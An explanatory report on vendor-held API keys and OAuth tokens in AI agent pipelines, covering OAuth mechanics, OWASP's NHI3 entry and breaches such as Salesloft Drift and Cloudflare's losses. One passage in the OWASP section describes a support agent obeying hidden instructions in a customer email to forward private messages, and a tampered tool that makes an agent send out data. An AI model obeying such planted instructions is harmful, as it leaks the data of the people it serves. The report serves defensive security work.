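# Vulnerable third-party non-human identities: how vendor accounts and API keys expose AI agent pipelines

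## How an AI agent pipeline gives outside services access

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works out the steps of a task and carries them out through other software, for instance by looking up a record or sending a message. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) describes agents as hybrids of AI models and conventional programs. An agent's tools are the functions it uses to read or change anything outside itself, and they may come from the agent's designer or from another company. An agent pipeline is the whole chain that a task passes through: the model, the tools, the connectors that link them to particular services, and the services themselves. A vendor is any outside organisation whose service or software the pipeline relies on.

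Most services in that chain require a credential. A non-human identity (NHI) is an account or credential that software, not a person, uses to access a system. An NHI is third-party when an outside vendor, or code the vendor wrote, holds it or uses it to reach an organisation's systems. Someone who breaks into the vendor and copies these credentials can do whatever the vendor's customers had allowed the vendor to do, without having to attack the customers themselves. OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software security risks, gave the problem its own entry, NHI3:2025, in 2025.

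*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis of 27 million non-human identities (NHIs), which outnumbered human identities by 144 to 1. *Non-Human Identity Security* (Silva, Guetta and Skverer, 2024) estimated about ten non-human connections for every user. Silva and colleagues wrote for Astrix, which sells software for managing NHIs. The two figures cannot show growth because the first counts identities and the second counts connections. Neither gives the share that vendors hold.

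### A support agent with four connections

Suppose a company sells furniture online and runs a support agent on a platform it rents from a vendor. A customer writes that her table arrived with a broken leg and that somebody promised her a refund. The agent sends her message to a model provider, a vendor that sells access to an AI model through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), and the model returns a next step. The agent then reads her order in the customer database, which a different vendor hosts. It searches the support mailbox for the promise, finds it, and posts a note to the refunds team in the company's chat service.

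One complaint has now involved five outside firms, including the agent platform, which needs a credential to connect to each of the other four. For the model provider, the company uses an API key, a secret string that identifies the caller and usually stays valid until someone revokes it. For the database, the mailbox and the chat service, it uses OAuth, a standard that lets a user or administrator authorize one application to act on data held in another without sharing a password. OAuth issues a short-lived access token for making requests and often a longer-lived refresh token, which the application exchanges for new access tokens.

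API keys and ordinary OAuth tokens are both bearer credentials, which work for anyone who presents them, without proof that the presenter is the rightful holder. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that anyone who has a bearer token can use it "in any way that any other party in possession of it can". The program adds a line to its request containing the word "Bearer" followed by the token. The service checks whether the token is valid, and a stolen copy passes the same check.

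The harm from a copied credential depends on its reach, meaning the systems, data and actions available to whoever holds it. Reach includes any other credentials found in those systems. A token that can only read the support mailbox can still have wide reach, because staff email each other passwords and a customer or supplier may have sent an API key there years ago.

### Two directions of access

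In the furniture company's pipeline, the agent platform holds tokens for the mailbox, the database and the chat service. These tokens give a vendor access to the company's own systems. Silva and colleagues describe this arrangement for business services such as Salesforce, GitHub and Microsoft 365. Their main complaint is that the vendor that owns the connected application also stores the tokens. The customer has no say in how the vendor secures them or how often it rotates them (replaces them with new ones). Even if the vendor keeps its tokens in a dedicated vault, the vendor usually owns the vault too, so the customer's security staff cannot see who has taken what out of it.

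The company also holds a key to the model provider's service, which gives the provider no access to the company's mailbox or database. The agent needs to read this key and runs on the rented platform, so the company enters the key in the platform's settings, where a second vendor stores it. Someone who steals the key from the platform can run the model at the company's expense and open whatever else in the account the key permits, even if the model provider did nothing wrong and its servers were not breached. Because the account with the model provider is one of the company's systems, the key counts as a third-party NHI as soon as the platform has it.

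Some agent platforms store credentials with a credential broker, a service that holds them centrally and makes authenticated requests for users or agents. The agent never handles the raw secret, so an attacker cannot trick the model into revealing it. The drawback is that the broker holds many customers' tokens for many services.

### How OAuth hands over access

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard's main document, defines four roles. In the mailbox connection, the resource owner is the company, represented by its support manager. The client is the agent platform, the authorisation server is the email provider's login system, and the resource server is the machine that holds the mail. Before any customer connects, the platform registers with the email provider and receives a public client identifier and, normally, a client secret, which works as the platform's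 own password.

1. The manager clicks "connect mailbox". The platform sends her browser to the email provider with its client identifier, a return address and the scope it wants. A scope is the list of actions and data that a token permits, such as reading mail but not sending it.
2. The email provider checks who she is, with a password and perhaps a code from her phone, and shows a consent screen that lists the platform's request. She approves. The platform never sees her password, and the provider may grant a narrower scope than the platform asked for.
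3. The provider sends her browser back to the return address with an authorisation code attached. Hardt recommends that the code last ten minutes at most, and the platform may use it only once. If anyone presents it again, the provider must refuse and should revoke the tokens it has already issued for that code.
4. The platform's server contacts the provider directly, presents the code and its client secret, and receives an access token and, if the provider chooses, a refresh token. The tokens do not pass through the manager's browser. In the sample reply that Jones and Hardt print, the access token lasts 3,600 seconds.
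5. The platform attaches the access token to each request for mail. The mail server checks that the token is valid and that the scope covers the request, and answers.
6. When the access token expires, the platform presents the refresh token and its client secret to the provider and receives a new access token, with the same scope or a narrower one. Nobody at the furniture company takes part in this step, and it can repeat for months.

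After this setup, the company's credentials are stored in several places, most of them outside the company. Hardt notes that an application running on a web server stores its tokens on that server, where the resource owner, in this case the manager who approved the connection, cannot access them.

| Secret | Where it sits | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's password and second factor | With the manager; the email provider checks them | Her whole account |
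| Authorisation code | Her browser, then the platform's server, for minutes | One exchange for tokens, normally only together with the client secret |
| Platform's client secret | The platform's servers | Token exchange and renewal in the platform's name, for all its customers |
| Access token | The platform's servers | The mailbox, within the scope, until it expires |
| Refresh token | The platform's servers | New access tokens, until it expires or someone revokes it |
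| API key for the model | The platform's settings store, and anywhere else the company pasted it | The company's account with the model provider |

Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, protects the second step of the flow but none of the later ones. When a request for mail arrives, the mail server checks the token, which it accepts as proof of a completed login. When the platform renews its access, the email provider authenticates the platform. Neither check sends a prompt to the manager's phone. A thief who copies a live access token can therefore use it without her password or second factor, though the token will soon expire.

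A refresh token is more useful to an attacker than an access token. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains that a refresh token represents all the access the customer granted to that client, and that anyone who can replay it can get new access tokens. It also defends the design, because without refresh tokens services might issue access tokens that last much longer. The standard ties a refresh token to the client that received it, so for a server-based application a thief also needs the client secret. This helps if the token leaks alone, for example in a log file, but it helps much less against an intruder inside the agent platform, because the platform must have access to both the token and the secret to renew its access.

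The exposure window is the time from the theft of a credential until it stops working, and the usual ways of closing it can fail. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that a refresh token expire once the client has been inactive for a while, but a support agent that works every day is never inactive. They also allow, but do not require, services to revoke refresh tokens when the user changes her password, so the manager may change hers after a scare and leave the stolen token working. The platform and the email provider can respond faster by changing the client secret. Hardt points out that this is much quicker than revoking a whole set of refresh tokens, and it stops an attacker who has only the old secret from using any of them. Access tokens already issued would still work until they expire, unless the service accepts only sender-constrained tokens, which require the presenter to prove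 knowledge of another secret.

### Pasting an API key instead

Setting up the model provider's key takes fewer steps. The manager logs in at the model provider, creates a key and pastes it into a settings page on the agent platform. She sees no consent screen naming the platform. The key has no expiry date or restriction on what it may do unless the provider offers these settings and she uses them.

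Hardt's OAuth standard opens with the problems of giving a third party one's own password. The third party has to store the password, and it gets far more access than it needs for as long as it likes. The owner can't shut out one third party without changing the password and shutting out all of them, and a breach at any of them exposes everything the password protects. A pasted API key avoids some of these problems because it is separate from the manager's login, and the company can create a different key for each vendor and revoke each one separately. But if the manager pastes the same key into the agent platform, a testing tool and a colleague's spreadsheet add-on, revoking it breaks all three, as changing a shared password would, and the provider's usage log may not show which of them leaked it.

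OAuth also leaves a record that a pasted key does not. The email provider knows that the agent platform holds a token for this mailbox, because the platform registered with it and identified itself at each renewal. If attackers breach the platform, the email provider can find every affected customer and cut off the platform's access. The model provider has no list of affected customers, because the calls come from the furniture company's account and nothing in the key shows that an agent platform is storing it. Only the furniture company would know where it pasted the key, and only if it kept a record.

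Access tokens and API keys also differ in how they are replaced. The platform replaces access tokens automatically, as often as every hour if needed. To replace an API key, a person has to create a new one, paste it everywhere the old one was used, and then revoke the old one. The agent stops working anywhere the old key was left in place, which helps explain why keys stay in use for years. Otsuka and colleagues cite a source reporting that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as a separate identity.

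One weak point of OAuth is the consent screen. Silva and colleagues argue that people click through it from habit, and that even a careful reader can misjudge it. In one example, the screen asked for permission to "View and manage customer related information", but approval gave the application full access to a Google Cloud account. In Astrix's research, 23% of the applications connected to Google Workspace could read, write and delete an organisation's most sensitive data, and half of the active tokens between Salesforce and outside applications were not in use. These are a seller's figures from early 2024, and today's may differ. Unused tokens are still a risk, because a thief can use a forgotten bearer credential as easily as one in daily use.

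### What agents change

Companies linked their software to vendors long before agents existed. A conventional integration might copy new orders into the accounting system every night. Its developer knows both systems and knows that the job needs to read orders and create invoices, so they can request exactly that access. Kim and colleagues say agents differ because the model can choose the steps while the task is running, based on what it has just read, whereas the developer of traditional software has mostly set them in advance.

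One consequence is that an agent needs more connectors. The nightly job joins two systems, while the support agent needed four services to deal with one broken table leg. The agent's platform therefore stores several credentials for each customer. An intruder who gets into that store can take them all and combine the access they give: names from the database, past messages from the mailbox, and a trusted account in the chat service.

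Many newer connectors are MCP servers, programs that offer an agent tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. A server running on the user's own machine reads its credentials from the environment, meaning settings the machine passes to the program, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) directs. For a remote server, the agent's side holds a token if the server requires one, and the server's operator holds the credentials for any service the server connects to.

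Connecting such servers is also getting easier. The Model Context Protocol blog announces an extension that lets an organisation grant access centrally, so employees find the servers already connected when they first log in and don't have to approve each one separately through OAuth. This should give administrators a better overview than hundreds of individual approvals would, but an employee may also use a connector without ever having seen what it can do.

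Scopes widen because nobody knows the task in advance. The refund promise could have been in any message, so the manager gave the agent the entire mailbox to search. No permission limited to messages about table legs was available, and one would have been useless for the next complaint. Under the MCP specification, clients should request only the scopes they need, and servers should name the required scopes when they reject a request that carries no token. If a server names none, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. That list is meant to hold only the minimum for basic use, with more scopes requested on demand, but each server's author decides what goes on it. When a server refuses an agent's request for lack of permission, the client asks for the scopes it requested before plus those the new operation requires, so that it doesn't lose permissions it still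 needs. Over a long connection, the scope can therefore grow with every new kind of task, and the specification describes no step for reducing it.

Otsuka and colleagues describe agents as working across organisations mostly without continuous human supervision, which the furniture company wants because customers send complaints overnight. A credential for unattended work has to be stored where a program can use it without asking anyone. It can be a refresh token, an API key, or the secret used in what Hardt calls OAuth's client credentials grant, in which the program presents its own secret and obtains a token without a user's involvement. Running unattended probably also makes theft harder to notice. A thousand extra queries at noon would stand out against the nightly accounting job's fixed schedule, but an agent that picks its own steps is much less predictable, so a thief's searches through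 the mailbox may look like the agent's normal work on a busy day.

The last difference appears when vendors call other vendors. Suppose the agent platform asks a returns company's agent to arrange collection of the table, and that agent calls a courier's booking service and its own model provider. The manager's consent screen named only the agent platform. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but cannot adequately handle a chain of them. In principle, each step should narrow the permissions so that the courier's software can never do more than the manager allowed. They find no deployed standard for verifying this along the whole chain.

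The MCP specification requires a server to reject any token that was not meant for it and forbids it to pass such tokens along, so the token for the first server cannot be reused further down the chain. The server needs a separate credential for whatever it calls next. How it authenticates there falls outside the specification, as Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) points out, and may involve only an API key in a settings variable. The rule limits what an attacker can reach with any one stolen token, but it also increases the number of credentials. In the furniture company's case, the returns company and the courier may each hold a credential related to its customers' orders that the manager did not approve.

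## What the OWASP category covers

The best-known list from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is its Top 10 for web applications, which it describes as an awareness document. The Non-Human Identities (NHI) Top 10 uses the same format. The Hacker News' *OWASP NHI Top 10* (2025) reported on the NHI list in January 2025, when it was new. Vulnerable Third-Party NHI is third, after improper offboarding and secret leakage. The other seven entries cover weak authentication, excess privilege, cloud deployment settings, long-lived secrets, poor separation of test and live systems, reuse of one credential in several places, and people using accounts meant for software.

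Skverer (2025) writes in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* that experts from security companies led the project. He works for one of those companies, Astrix, and co-wrote the 2024 paper by Silva and colleagues. Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, writes that OWASP "solicited the help" of Orca and several other vendors. In Astrix's launch post, Skverer also presents a dashboard that shows customers how they stand against the ten entries. These firms examine many customers' accounts, so they are well placed to know which weaknesses are common, but they also earn more when buyers treat NHIs as a separate problem that needs its own product.

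### The entry for third-party NHIs

Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *OWASP NHI Top 10* paraphrases NHI3 as covering the outside tools and services that developers connect to their work. Many developers add third-party extensions to their integrated development environment (IDE), the program in which they write code. An extension often needs broad access to the developer's machine and, through it, to code repositories, databases and cloud systems. Companies therefore give third parties API keys, access tokens and SSH keys (credentials for logging in to remote machines). An attacker who obtains these credentials can damage those systems, move from one to another, or insert code into the company's software.

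A second paraphrase, Kratikal's *Top 10 Non-Human Identities Risks by OWASP*, gives three examples: an IDE connected to a code repository, an extension with access to cloud resources, and a service provider that handles sensitive data. The furniture company's agent platform fits the last example. An MCP server on an employee's laptop is much like an IDE extension, because it is third-party code running on a machine that holds the company's credentials.

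Orca Security says an extension can become dangerous through a security flaw or a malicious update. The attacker can then harvest credentials or misuse the extension's existing permissions, and the right response depends on which the attacker does. If a thief copies the furniture company's mailbox token and leaves, revoking the token ends the access. If the intruder is still inside the agent platform and searches the mailbox through it, the intruder can use a replacement token too. Those searches would also reach the email provider from the platform's usual servers, so they would be harder to tell from the agent's own.

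Commentators illustrate NHI3 with incidents of both types. Resilient Cyber cites a 2024 finding that thousands of malicious extensions in the marketplace for Visual Studio Code, a code editor, had been installed millions of times. Orca Security cites a malicious plugin for JetBrains' development tools and the breach of CircleCI, which builds and deploys its customers' software and stored their secrets. The Hacker News also cites CircleCI, along with breaches at Okta and GitHub. Astrix Security's *OWASP NHI Top 10* adds Sisense, where attackers used stolen credentials to get into customers' systems. None of these incidents involved an AI agent, and the NHI3 entry doesn't require one.

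Both paraphrases list the same three measures:

- Vet third-party integrations and limit their number and access.
- Monitor what the third parties do, so that unusual behaviour shows up.
- Use short-lived credentials, or at least rotate them.

Resilient Cyber says this is hard in practice, because a large organisation may use hundreds or thousands of online services and have little or no inventory of them. GitGuardian's *OWASP Top 10 Non-Human Identity Risks* emphasises the preparatory work of checking partners' security practices and mapping which outside services a company's software calls. The furniture company could draw such a map in an afternoon, but the email provider decides how long the mailbox token lasts.

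### How OWASP ranked the risks

*OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja*, Takeyama's unofficial Japanese translation of the list, includes OWASP's ranking criteria (*ランキング基準*). OWASP gives each risk four scores from 1 to 3.

| Factor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | Hard | Average | Easy |
| Prevalence | Uncommon | Common | Widespread |
| Detectability | Easy | Average | Hard |
| Technical impact | Low | Moderate | Severe |

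A higher score is always worse, so a weakness that is hard to detect scores 3 for detectability. The exploitability score is based on the assumption that the organisation is already vulnerable and the attacker knows enough to try. Prevalence is how widespread the weakness is before any countermeasures. Detectability is how hard it would be for an organisation with ordinary detection tools to identify the weakness, and impact is the worst plausible result.

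The scores cover only inherent risk. OWASP left out the likelihood of any particular threat and the circumstances of any particular organisation, so third place does not mean that vendor breaches are the third most frequent cause of NHI incidents. The rank also does not account for how many vendors a company has or how careful they are, although both greatly affect its risk. The criteria page gives no formula for combining the four scores, so a reader who disagrees with one of them cannot calculate how far the entry should move in the ranking.

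The exploitability assumption matters a good deal for NHI3. Breaking into a well-run agent platform may be very difficult, but the method assumes the organisation is already exposed and considers only how hard the access is to use. A bearer token is easy to use. The worst-case rule also raises the rating, because it is based on the vendor credential that opens the whole customer database rather than the one that reads a shared calendar.

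Some outside figures indicate how common the problem is and how easily it is detected, but they all come from companies with something to sell. Astrix Security cites a report by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, in which 29% of NHI incidents had links to compromised external integrations and 38% of organisations had little or no visibility into third-party vendors. The 29% may be too low, since an organisation that cannot see its vendors will probably miss some of the incidents they cause. Orca Security found an average of four third-party integrations with NHIs per organisation. The true average is likely to be higher, because Orca counted only the cloud roles used by integrations that its own product recognises.

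### Boundaries with the neighbouring entries

NHI3 covers who holds a credential, while improper offboarding (NHI1), secret leakage (NHI2), excess privilege (NHI5) and long-lived secrets (NHI7) cover problems with the credential itself or how a company handles it. A vendor can hold a credential that is also forgotten, leaked, overprivileged and long-lived, so one theft can fall under all five categories.

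The Salesloft Drift incident of August 2025 shows the overlap. Drift is a sales chatbot that companies connected to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Attackers took over the chatbot's OAuth tokens, and Palo Alto Networks' *SaaS Supply Chain Security* reports that the attack affected more than 700 organisations.

| Entry | What is wrong | What would place a Drift customer here |
|---|---|---|
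| NHI1, improper offboarding | Nobody removed the credential when the need for it ended | The customer had stopped using the chatbot but never disconnected it |
| NHI2, secret leakage | A secret ended up somewhere unsafe, such as source code or a plain-text file | Staff had typed passwords or keys into records that the chatbot could read |
| NHI3, vulnerable third-party NHI | An outside party holds the credential, and an attacker gets it there | The vendor held a token for the customer's Salesforce account |
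| NHI5, excess privilege | The credential permits more than the job needs | The token allowed bulk exports that the chatbot never had to make |
| NHI7, long-lived secrets | The credential stays valid for too long | The stolen token would have gone on working until someone revoked it |

The advice that followed the incident also spans at least three of the entries. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) told security chiefs to list their OAuth integrations, cut their permissions, require short-lived tokens, and treat a bulk export at an odd hour as a violation of trust.

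One way to separate them is by what would have prevented the theft. If the vendor had kept the attackers out, most Drift customers' tokens would not have been stolen, however broad or long-lived they were, so NHI3 is the best single label. Excess privilege and long life determine how much the attackers could take and for how long. A customer with a narrow token would still have been a victim, but would have lost less.

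Security companies apply the OWASP categories inconsistently. Orca Security reports that 47% of organisations using Amazon's cloud have at least one third-party role unused for 90 days, and classifies the finding under NHI1. Astrix Security lists excessive permissions and hard-coded credentials among the causes of NHI3, although they fit equally well under NHI5 and NHI2 respectively. Anyone comparing incident counts by category needs to know how each source assigned incidents to categories.

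### Related OWASP lists

The 2025 edition of the main OWASP Top 10 has its own supply-chain entry, A03:2025 Software Supply Chain Failures, which ranks third, according to ThaiCERT's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Highlights Supply Chain Risks and Misconfiguration of Systems* (2025). It covers more than the older category for vulnerable components. yisus-offsec's *A03:2025*, a set of unofficial notes, lists the parts of a modern application that the entry covers, including libraries, build tools, package registries, cloud services and developer tooling.

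Most of those parts go into the software a company builds, whereas NHI3 covers access that a company grants. A poisoned library that corrupts data without touching a credential belongs under A03 alone. The Drift theft fits NHI3 much better, since the attackers could read customer records without altering any customer's software. A broad reading of "cloud services" might bring it under A03 as well. A malicious extension that copies a developer's keys belongs under both. The gap between the two categories may be narrowing. In *OWASP Top 10 tackles supply chain risk* (2025), Rosario Mastrogiacomo argues that application security now depends on understanding how services grant each other access and how far a company trusts its third parties.

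Two older lists contain entries that are easy to confuse with NHI3. API10:2023, in OWASP's list for APIs, covers incoming data. Palo Alto Networks' *What Is Unsafe Consumption of APIs?* describes the risk that developers trust data from an outside API more than they would trust a user's input. If the courier's booking service returned malicious text that corrupted the furniture company's database, API10 would apply even if no credential was stolen. CICD-SEC-8, from the list for systems that build and deploy software, is much closer to NHI3. Palo Alto Networks illustrates it with an attacker who steals an outside service's access token and gains that service's access to a company's code.

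OWASP's newest list in this area, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, covers the risks that autonomous AI agents bring. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released the list on 10 December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors. NHI3, by contrast, applies to any software, including the nightly job that copies orders into the accounts. If a customer's email contains hidden instructions and the support agent obeys them by forwarding private messages, the agent has failed, but nobody has stolen anything from a vendor. A thief who copies the mailbox token from the platform's servers does steal from the vendor, and can do so even when the agent isn't running. An intruder who alters one of the platform's tools so that the agent sends out data during its normal work combines the two risks, and a company that checked itself against only one list could miss one of them.

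### Whether "non-human identity" is only a new name

In a February 2025 forum thread, *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10* (2025), one commenter dismissed the term "non-human identity" as "fancy wording" for regular service accounts, which administrators have long created for programs. Another replied that the list at least gives companies a structured way to audit themselves. The first commenter has a point about much of the list's content. Administrators worried about service accounts that were shared, forgotten or given too much access well before 2025, and Resilient Cyber concedes that many of the risks may not look new to experienced practitioners.

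The term is also broader than the old one. The Hacker News applies it to service accounts, API keys, OAuth applications and SSH keys, so it covers both identities and the secrets that prove them. Published ratios vary with what each source counts. Orca Security reports 50 NHIs for each human identity, while Otsuka and colleagues cite 144. Orca includes cloud roles and service accounts but not API keys or OAuth tokens, so its count would exclude the furniture company's mailbox token and model key.

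Defenders of the term point to differences in how companies have to manage these credentials. Dwayne McDaniel notes in ReversingLabs' *OWASP NHI Top 10* that a program can't answer a prompt on a phone, so it can't use multi-factor login. Kratikal adds that ownership is often unclear, so the developer who introduced a service, the IT department and the security team may each assume that another will retire its credentials. These arguments also apply to ordinary service accounts, so on their own they hardly justify a new name.

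The case is stronger when an outsider holds the credential. A company creates its own service account, stores the password and can delete the account when the program is retired. For the mailbox connection, the support manager gave the approval, the agent platform stores the token, and the email provider decides when it expires. NHI Mgmt Group observes that vendor credentials often outlive the business need for them. A company issues them for an integration or a support job, and they stay active long after it has stopped reviewing them. The furniture company would know if its own administrator resigned and could change the passwords he knew, but it would probably never hear that an engineer with access to the platform's token store had resigned. The same was true whenever a company gave a contractor the password to a service account, so the added risk comes from the "third-party" part of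 NHI3's title, whatever the account is called.

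## How stolen OAuth tokens carry a vendor's breach to its customers

A vendor's breach reaches its customers in four steps. If it began at the furniture company's agent platform, the attack would go like this:

1. Attackers get into the platform's systems, perhaps with a password copied from an employee's laptop. Nothing has changed at the furniture company, so its staff have nothing to notice.
2. The attackers copy the stored tokens, including those of every other customer.
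3. They present each token to the service that accepts it, and the email provider returns the mail. A short program can repeat this for hundreds of customers.
4. They search the downloaded data for passwords, keys and tokens. A working credential from the support mailbox may belong to the furniture company, or to a supplier that has never heard of the agent platform, and it gives the attackers another place to start.

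The damage is hard to contain because the attackers search for further credentials. Revoking the stolen tokens stops them from reading the mailbox, but any password they found there keeps working until its owner changes it.

### The theft of Drift's tokens

Salesloft owns Drift, the sales chatbot at the centre of the August 2025 thefts. According to the company's account on Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intrusion began months before any customer lost data. Between March and June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept source code. The intruder downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up workflows, automated jobs that run inside the account.

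Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, which dated the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September 2025. Mandiant found that the intruder had used GitHub personal access tokens, which let a program act as a particular GitHub user, to explore the account and list the secrets in it. The intruder also took code and environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and often include API keys and passwords. The intruder then got into Drift's servers on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

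Salesloft has published less about how the intruder moved between these systems. In September 2025 CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, noted that the company had not explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account. Mandiant's final summary mentions the personal access tokens but not where the intruder got them or how the intruder moved from GitHub to AWS. A key left in the code or environment variables is a likely explanation for the move to AWS, since the clean-up included replacing secrets found in code, but Salesloft has not confirmed this.

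Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst, says in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The intruder therefore did not have to attack each customer's connection separately. A customer that inspected its own Drift connection that summer would probably have found a chatbot working normally.

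### Ten days of queries

The attackers used the tokens against customers' Salesforce systems from 8 August to at least 18 August 2025, according to Google's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google tracks the attackers as UNC6395. Austin Larsen, the lead author, told CyberScoop that the attackers had automated the theft with a Python program.

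The attackers queried four types of Salesforce record, which Salesforce calls objects: accounts (a company's customers), opportunities (possible sales), users and cases (support requests). They first counted the records of each type, then retrieved details of the 20 active users who had logged in most recently and up to 10,000 cases at a time. Clari/Salesloft gives two more example queries. One collected the subject, description and comments of up to 2,000 cases, newest first, and the other searched a case field for patterns that might lead to secrets.

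These were ordinary database queries from an application the customer had authorised. Google and Salesforce both say the attackers did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

Support cases are a good place to look for credentials because people who need help send whatever might explain the problem, including logs, settings and sometimes passwords. The attackers exported the data first, then searched it. Larsen and colleagues report that they were looking for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a service where companies store and analyse large amounts of data. The identifier of a long-term AWS key begins with AKIA, so a plain text search can find it among thousands of messages. Google judged that harvesting credentials was the main purpose of the campaign. A stolen customer list would also have been valuable, but an AWS key could let the attackers into the servers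 where a company runs its products.

The attackers also deleted the query jobs they had created, but Salesforce's logs survived. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Google told CyberScoop that the attacks stopped then. The Salesforce tokens were therefore exposed for at least twelve days, and longer if the attackers had copied them well before first using them.

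The evidence supports only a rough estimate of hundreds of victim organisations. The figure of 700 comes from Larsen, who told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". Later accounts, including the one by Palo Alto Networks cited earlier, tend to leave out "potentially", but Google's figure may include companies whose tokens the attackers stole but could not use. Salesforce spoke of "a small number of customers". By early September The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact, which is almost certainly too low a count because a company can lose data without announcing it. TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident* repeats the attackers' claim of about 760 Salesforce systems and 1.5 billion records.

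### What Cloudflare lost

Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services for websites, used Drift to let website visitors contact it and kept its customer support cases in Salesforce. It published an unusually detailed account of its losses, reconstructing the attackers' movements from logs (Cloudflare, 2025).

| Date in August and September 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Attackers log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system with the stolen credential and list the types of record it holds |
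| 13–14 August | They study how the cases are structured, count accounts, contacts and users, and check how many requests Salesforce allows |
| 16 August | They count the cases |
| 17 August, 11:11–11:15 | They export the text of the cases and delete the export job |
| 20 August | Salesloft cuts Drift's connections to Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
| 26–29 August | Cloudflare replaces its own API tokens that it finds in the stolen text |
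| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies the customers whose data the attackers took |

The attackers prepared for more than four days, then switched to a different IP address and exported the data in just over three minutes. Cloudflare would have had very little time to respond to an alarm triggered by the export, but it had several days to detect the intrusion from the earlier queries.

The export contained the subject lines and text of the cases, along with customers' contact details, but no attachments. Some customers had sent secrets to Cloudflare's support staff, although the company does not ask them to. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It found no sign of misuse and replaced them all.

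A harvested credential can stay usable much longer than the token that exposed it. When Salesloft cut the connection on 20 August, the attackers had already had the case text for three days. The API tokens in that text kept working until Cloudflare replaced them, between nine and twelve days after the export. Cloudflare could search for these tokens because it knew their format, and it could replace them because it had issued them. If a customer had pasted in a password for another company's database, only the customer could arrange to change it. Cloudflare's formal notice reached those customers 16 days after the export.

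The attackers appear to have tested credentials during the campaign. Cloudflare's logs show that on 9 August, three days before they entered its Salesforce system, they tried to check whether a Cloudflare API token was valid. They used TruffleHog, a free program that searches text for secrets and can test the ones it finds, but the check failed. Cloudflare doesn't know where the token came from, but it names other Drift customers as a possible source. If the token did come from one of them, the attackers were testing stolen credentials within about a day of the campaign's first known theft.

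### Beyond Salesforce

Salesloft first told customers that the incident affected only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift Email, which connected the chatbot to mailboxes. The attackers had used these tokens on 9 August to read mail in what Larsen and colleagues call "a very small number" of accounts in Google Workspace, Google's email and document service for organisations. The tokens gave access only to accounts that a company had linked to Drift.

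Google revoked the Drift Email tokens after this discovery, so they may have worked for about a week longer than the Salesforce tokens. The new advice to customers was to treat every authentication token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

Elastic, a search software company, investigated its exposure because it used Drift, though nobody had told it that it was a victim. It found that its Salesforce data was safe but that the attackers may have been able to read mail arriving in one inbox. Elastic reports that it scanned that inbox, found a few messages from outside the company containing credentials that might still be valid, and warned the affected customers.

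Salesloft invalidated all the affected OAuth tokens at once by replacing the client keys it managed centrally. It could not do the same for customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys. Clari/Salesloft told customers to look up their integrations in Drift's settings and revoke each key at the outside service. Until they did, a copied key could keep working even though Salesloft had secured its own systems.

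A Google Cloud spokesperson says of the stolen data that "there certainly were secrets that belonged to victims" in AJC's *At least 700 organizations potentially impacted by hack of Atlanta tech firm* (2025). It is less clear whether the attackers used those secrets. In late August McLellan said that Mandiant had not seen any further use of them in its investigations at the time, but this was only days after the thefts.

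The most likely case of secrets from the Drift thefts being used later is a breach at Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage their existing customers. In November 2025, Salesforce revoked the tokens that linked Gainsight's applications to customers' Salesforce systems after noticing unusual activity. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers hit by yet another third-party vendor breach* reports that Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce systems. Gainsight had been a victim of the Drift thefts. TechRadar reports that a member of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data, claimed the group had used secrets from the Drift theft to get into Gainsight.

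If the claim is true, the attackers used data stolen through one vendor to get into another, which had about 1,000 customers of its own. That is consistent with Larsen's view that the same cluster of criminals was probably behind both campaigns. But Gainsight had not said how the attackers obtained its customers' tokens, and a group that sells stolen data has reason to exaggerate what it can do with that data.

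### From Context.ai to Vercel

Drift's customers had chosen to connect it to their systems. But Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers, had no contract with Context.ai, the small AI company whose lost token let attackers reach Vercel in the breach it disclosed on 19 April 2026. Context.ai had released an office suite in June 2025 with AI agents that helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Anyone could sign up, and an optional feature let the agents act in the user's other applications through another outside service, which Context.ai doesn't name.

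At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted the suite "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Context.ai adds that Vercel's own settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access to its Google Workspace. Context.ai also says, correctly, that Vercel is not its customer, but it still held a token that gave access to an account in Vercel's Workspace. That token was a third-party NHI whether or not Vercel had signed a contract.

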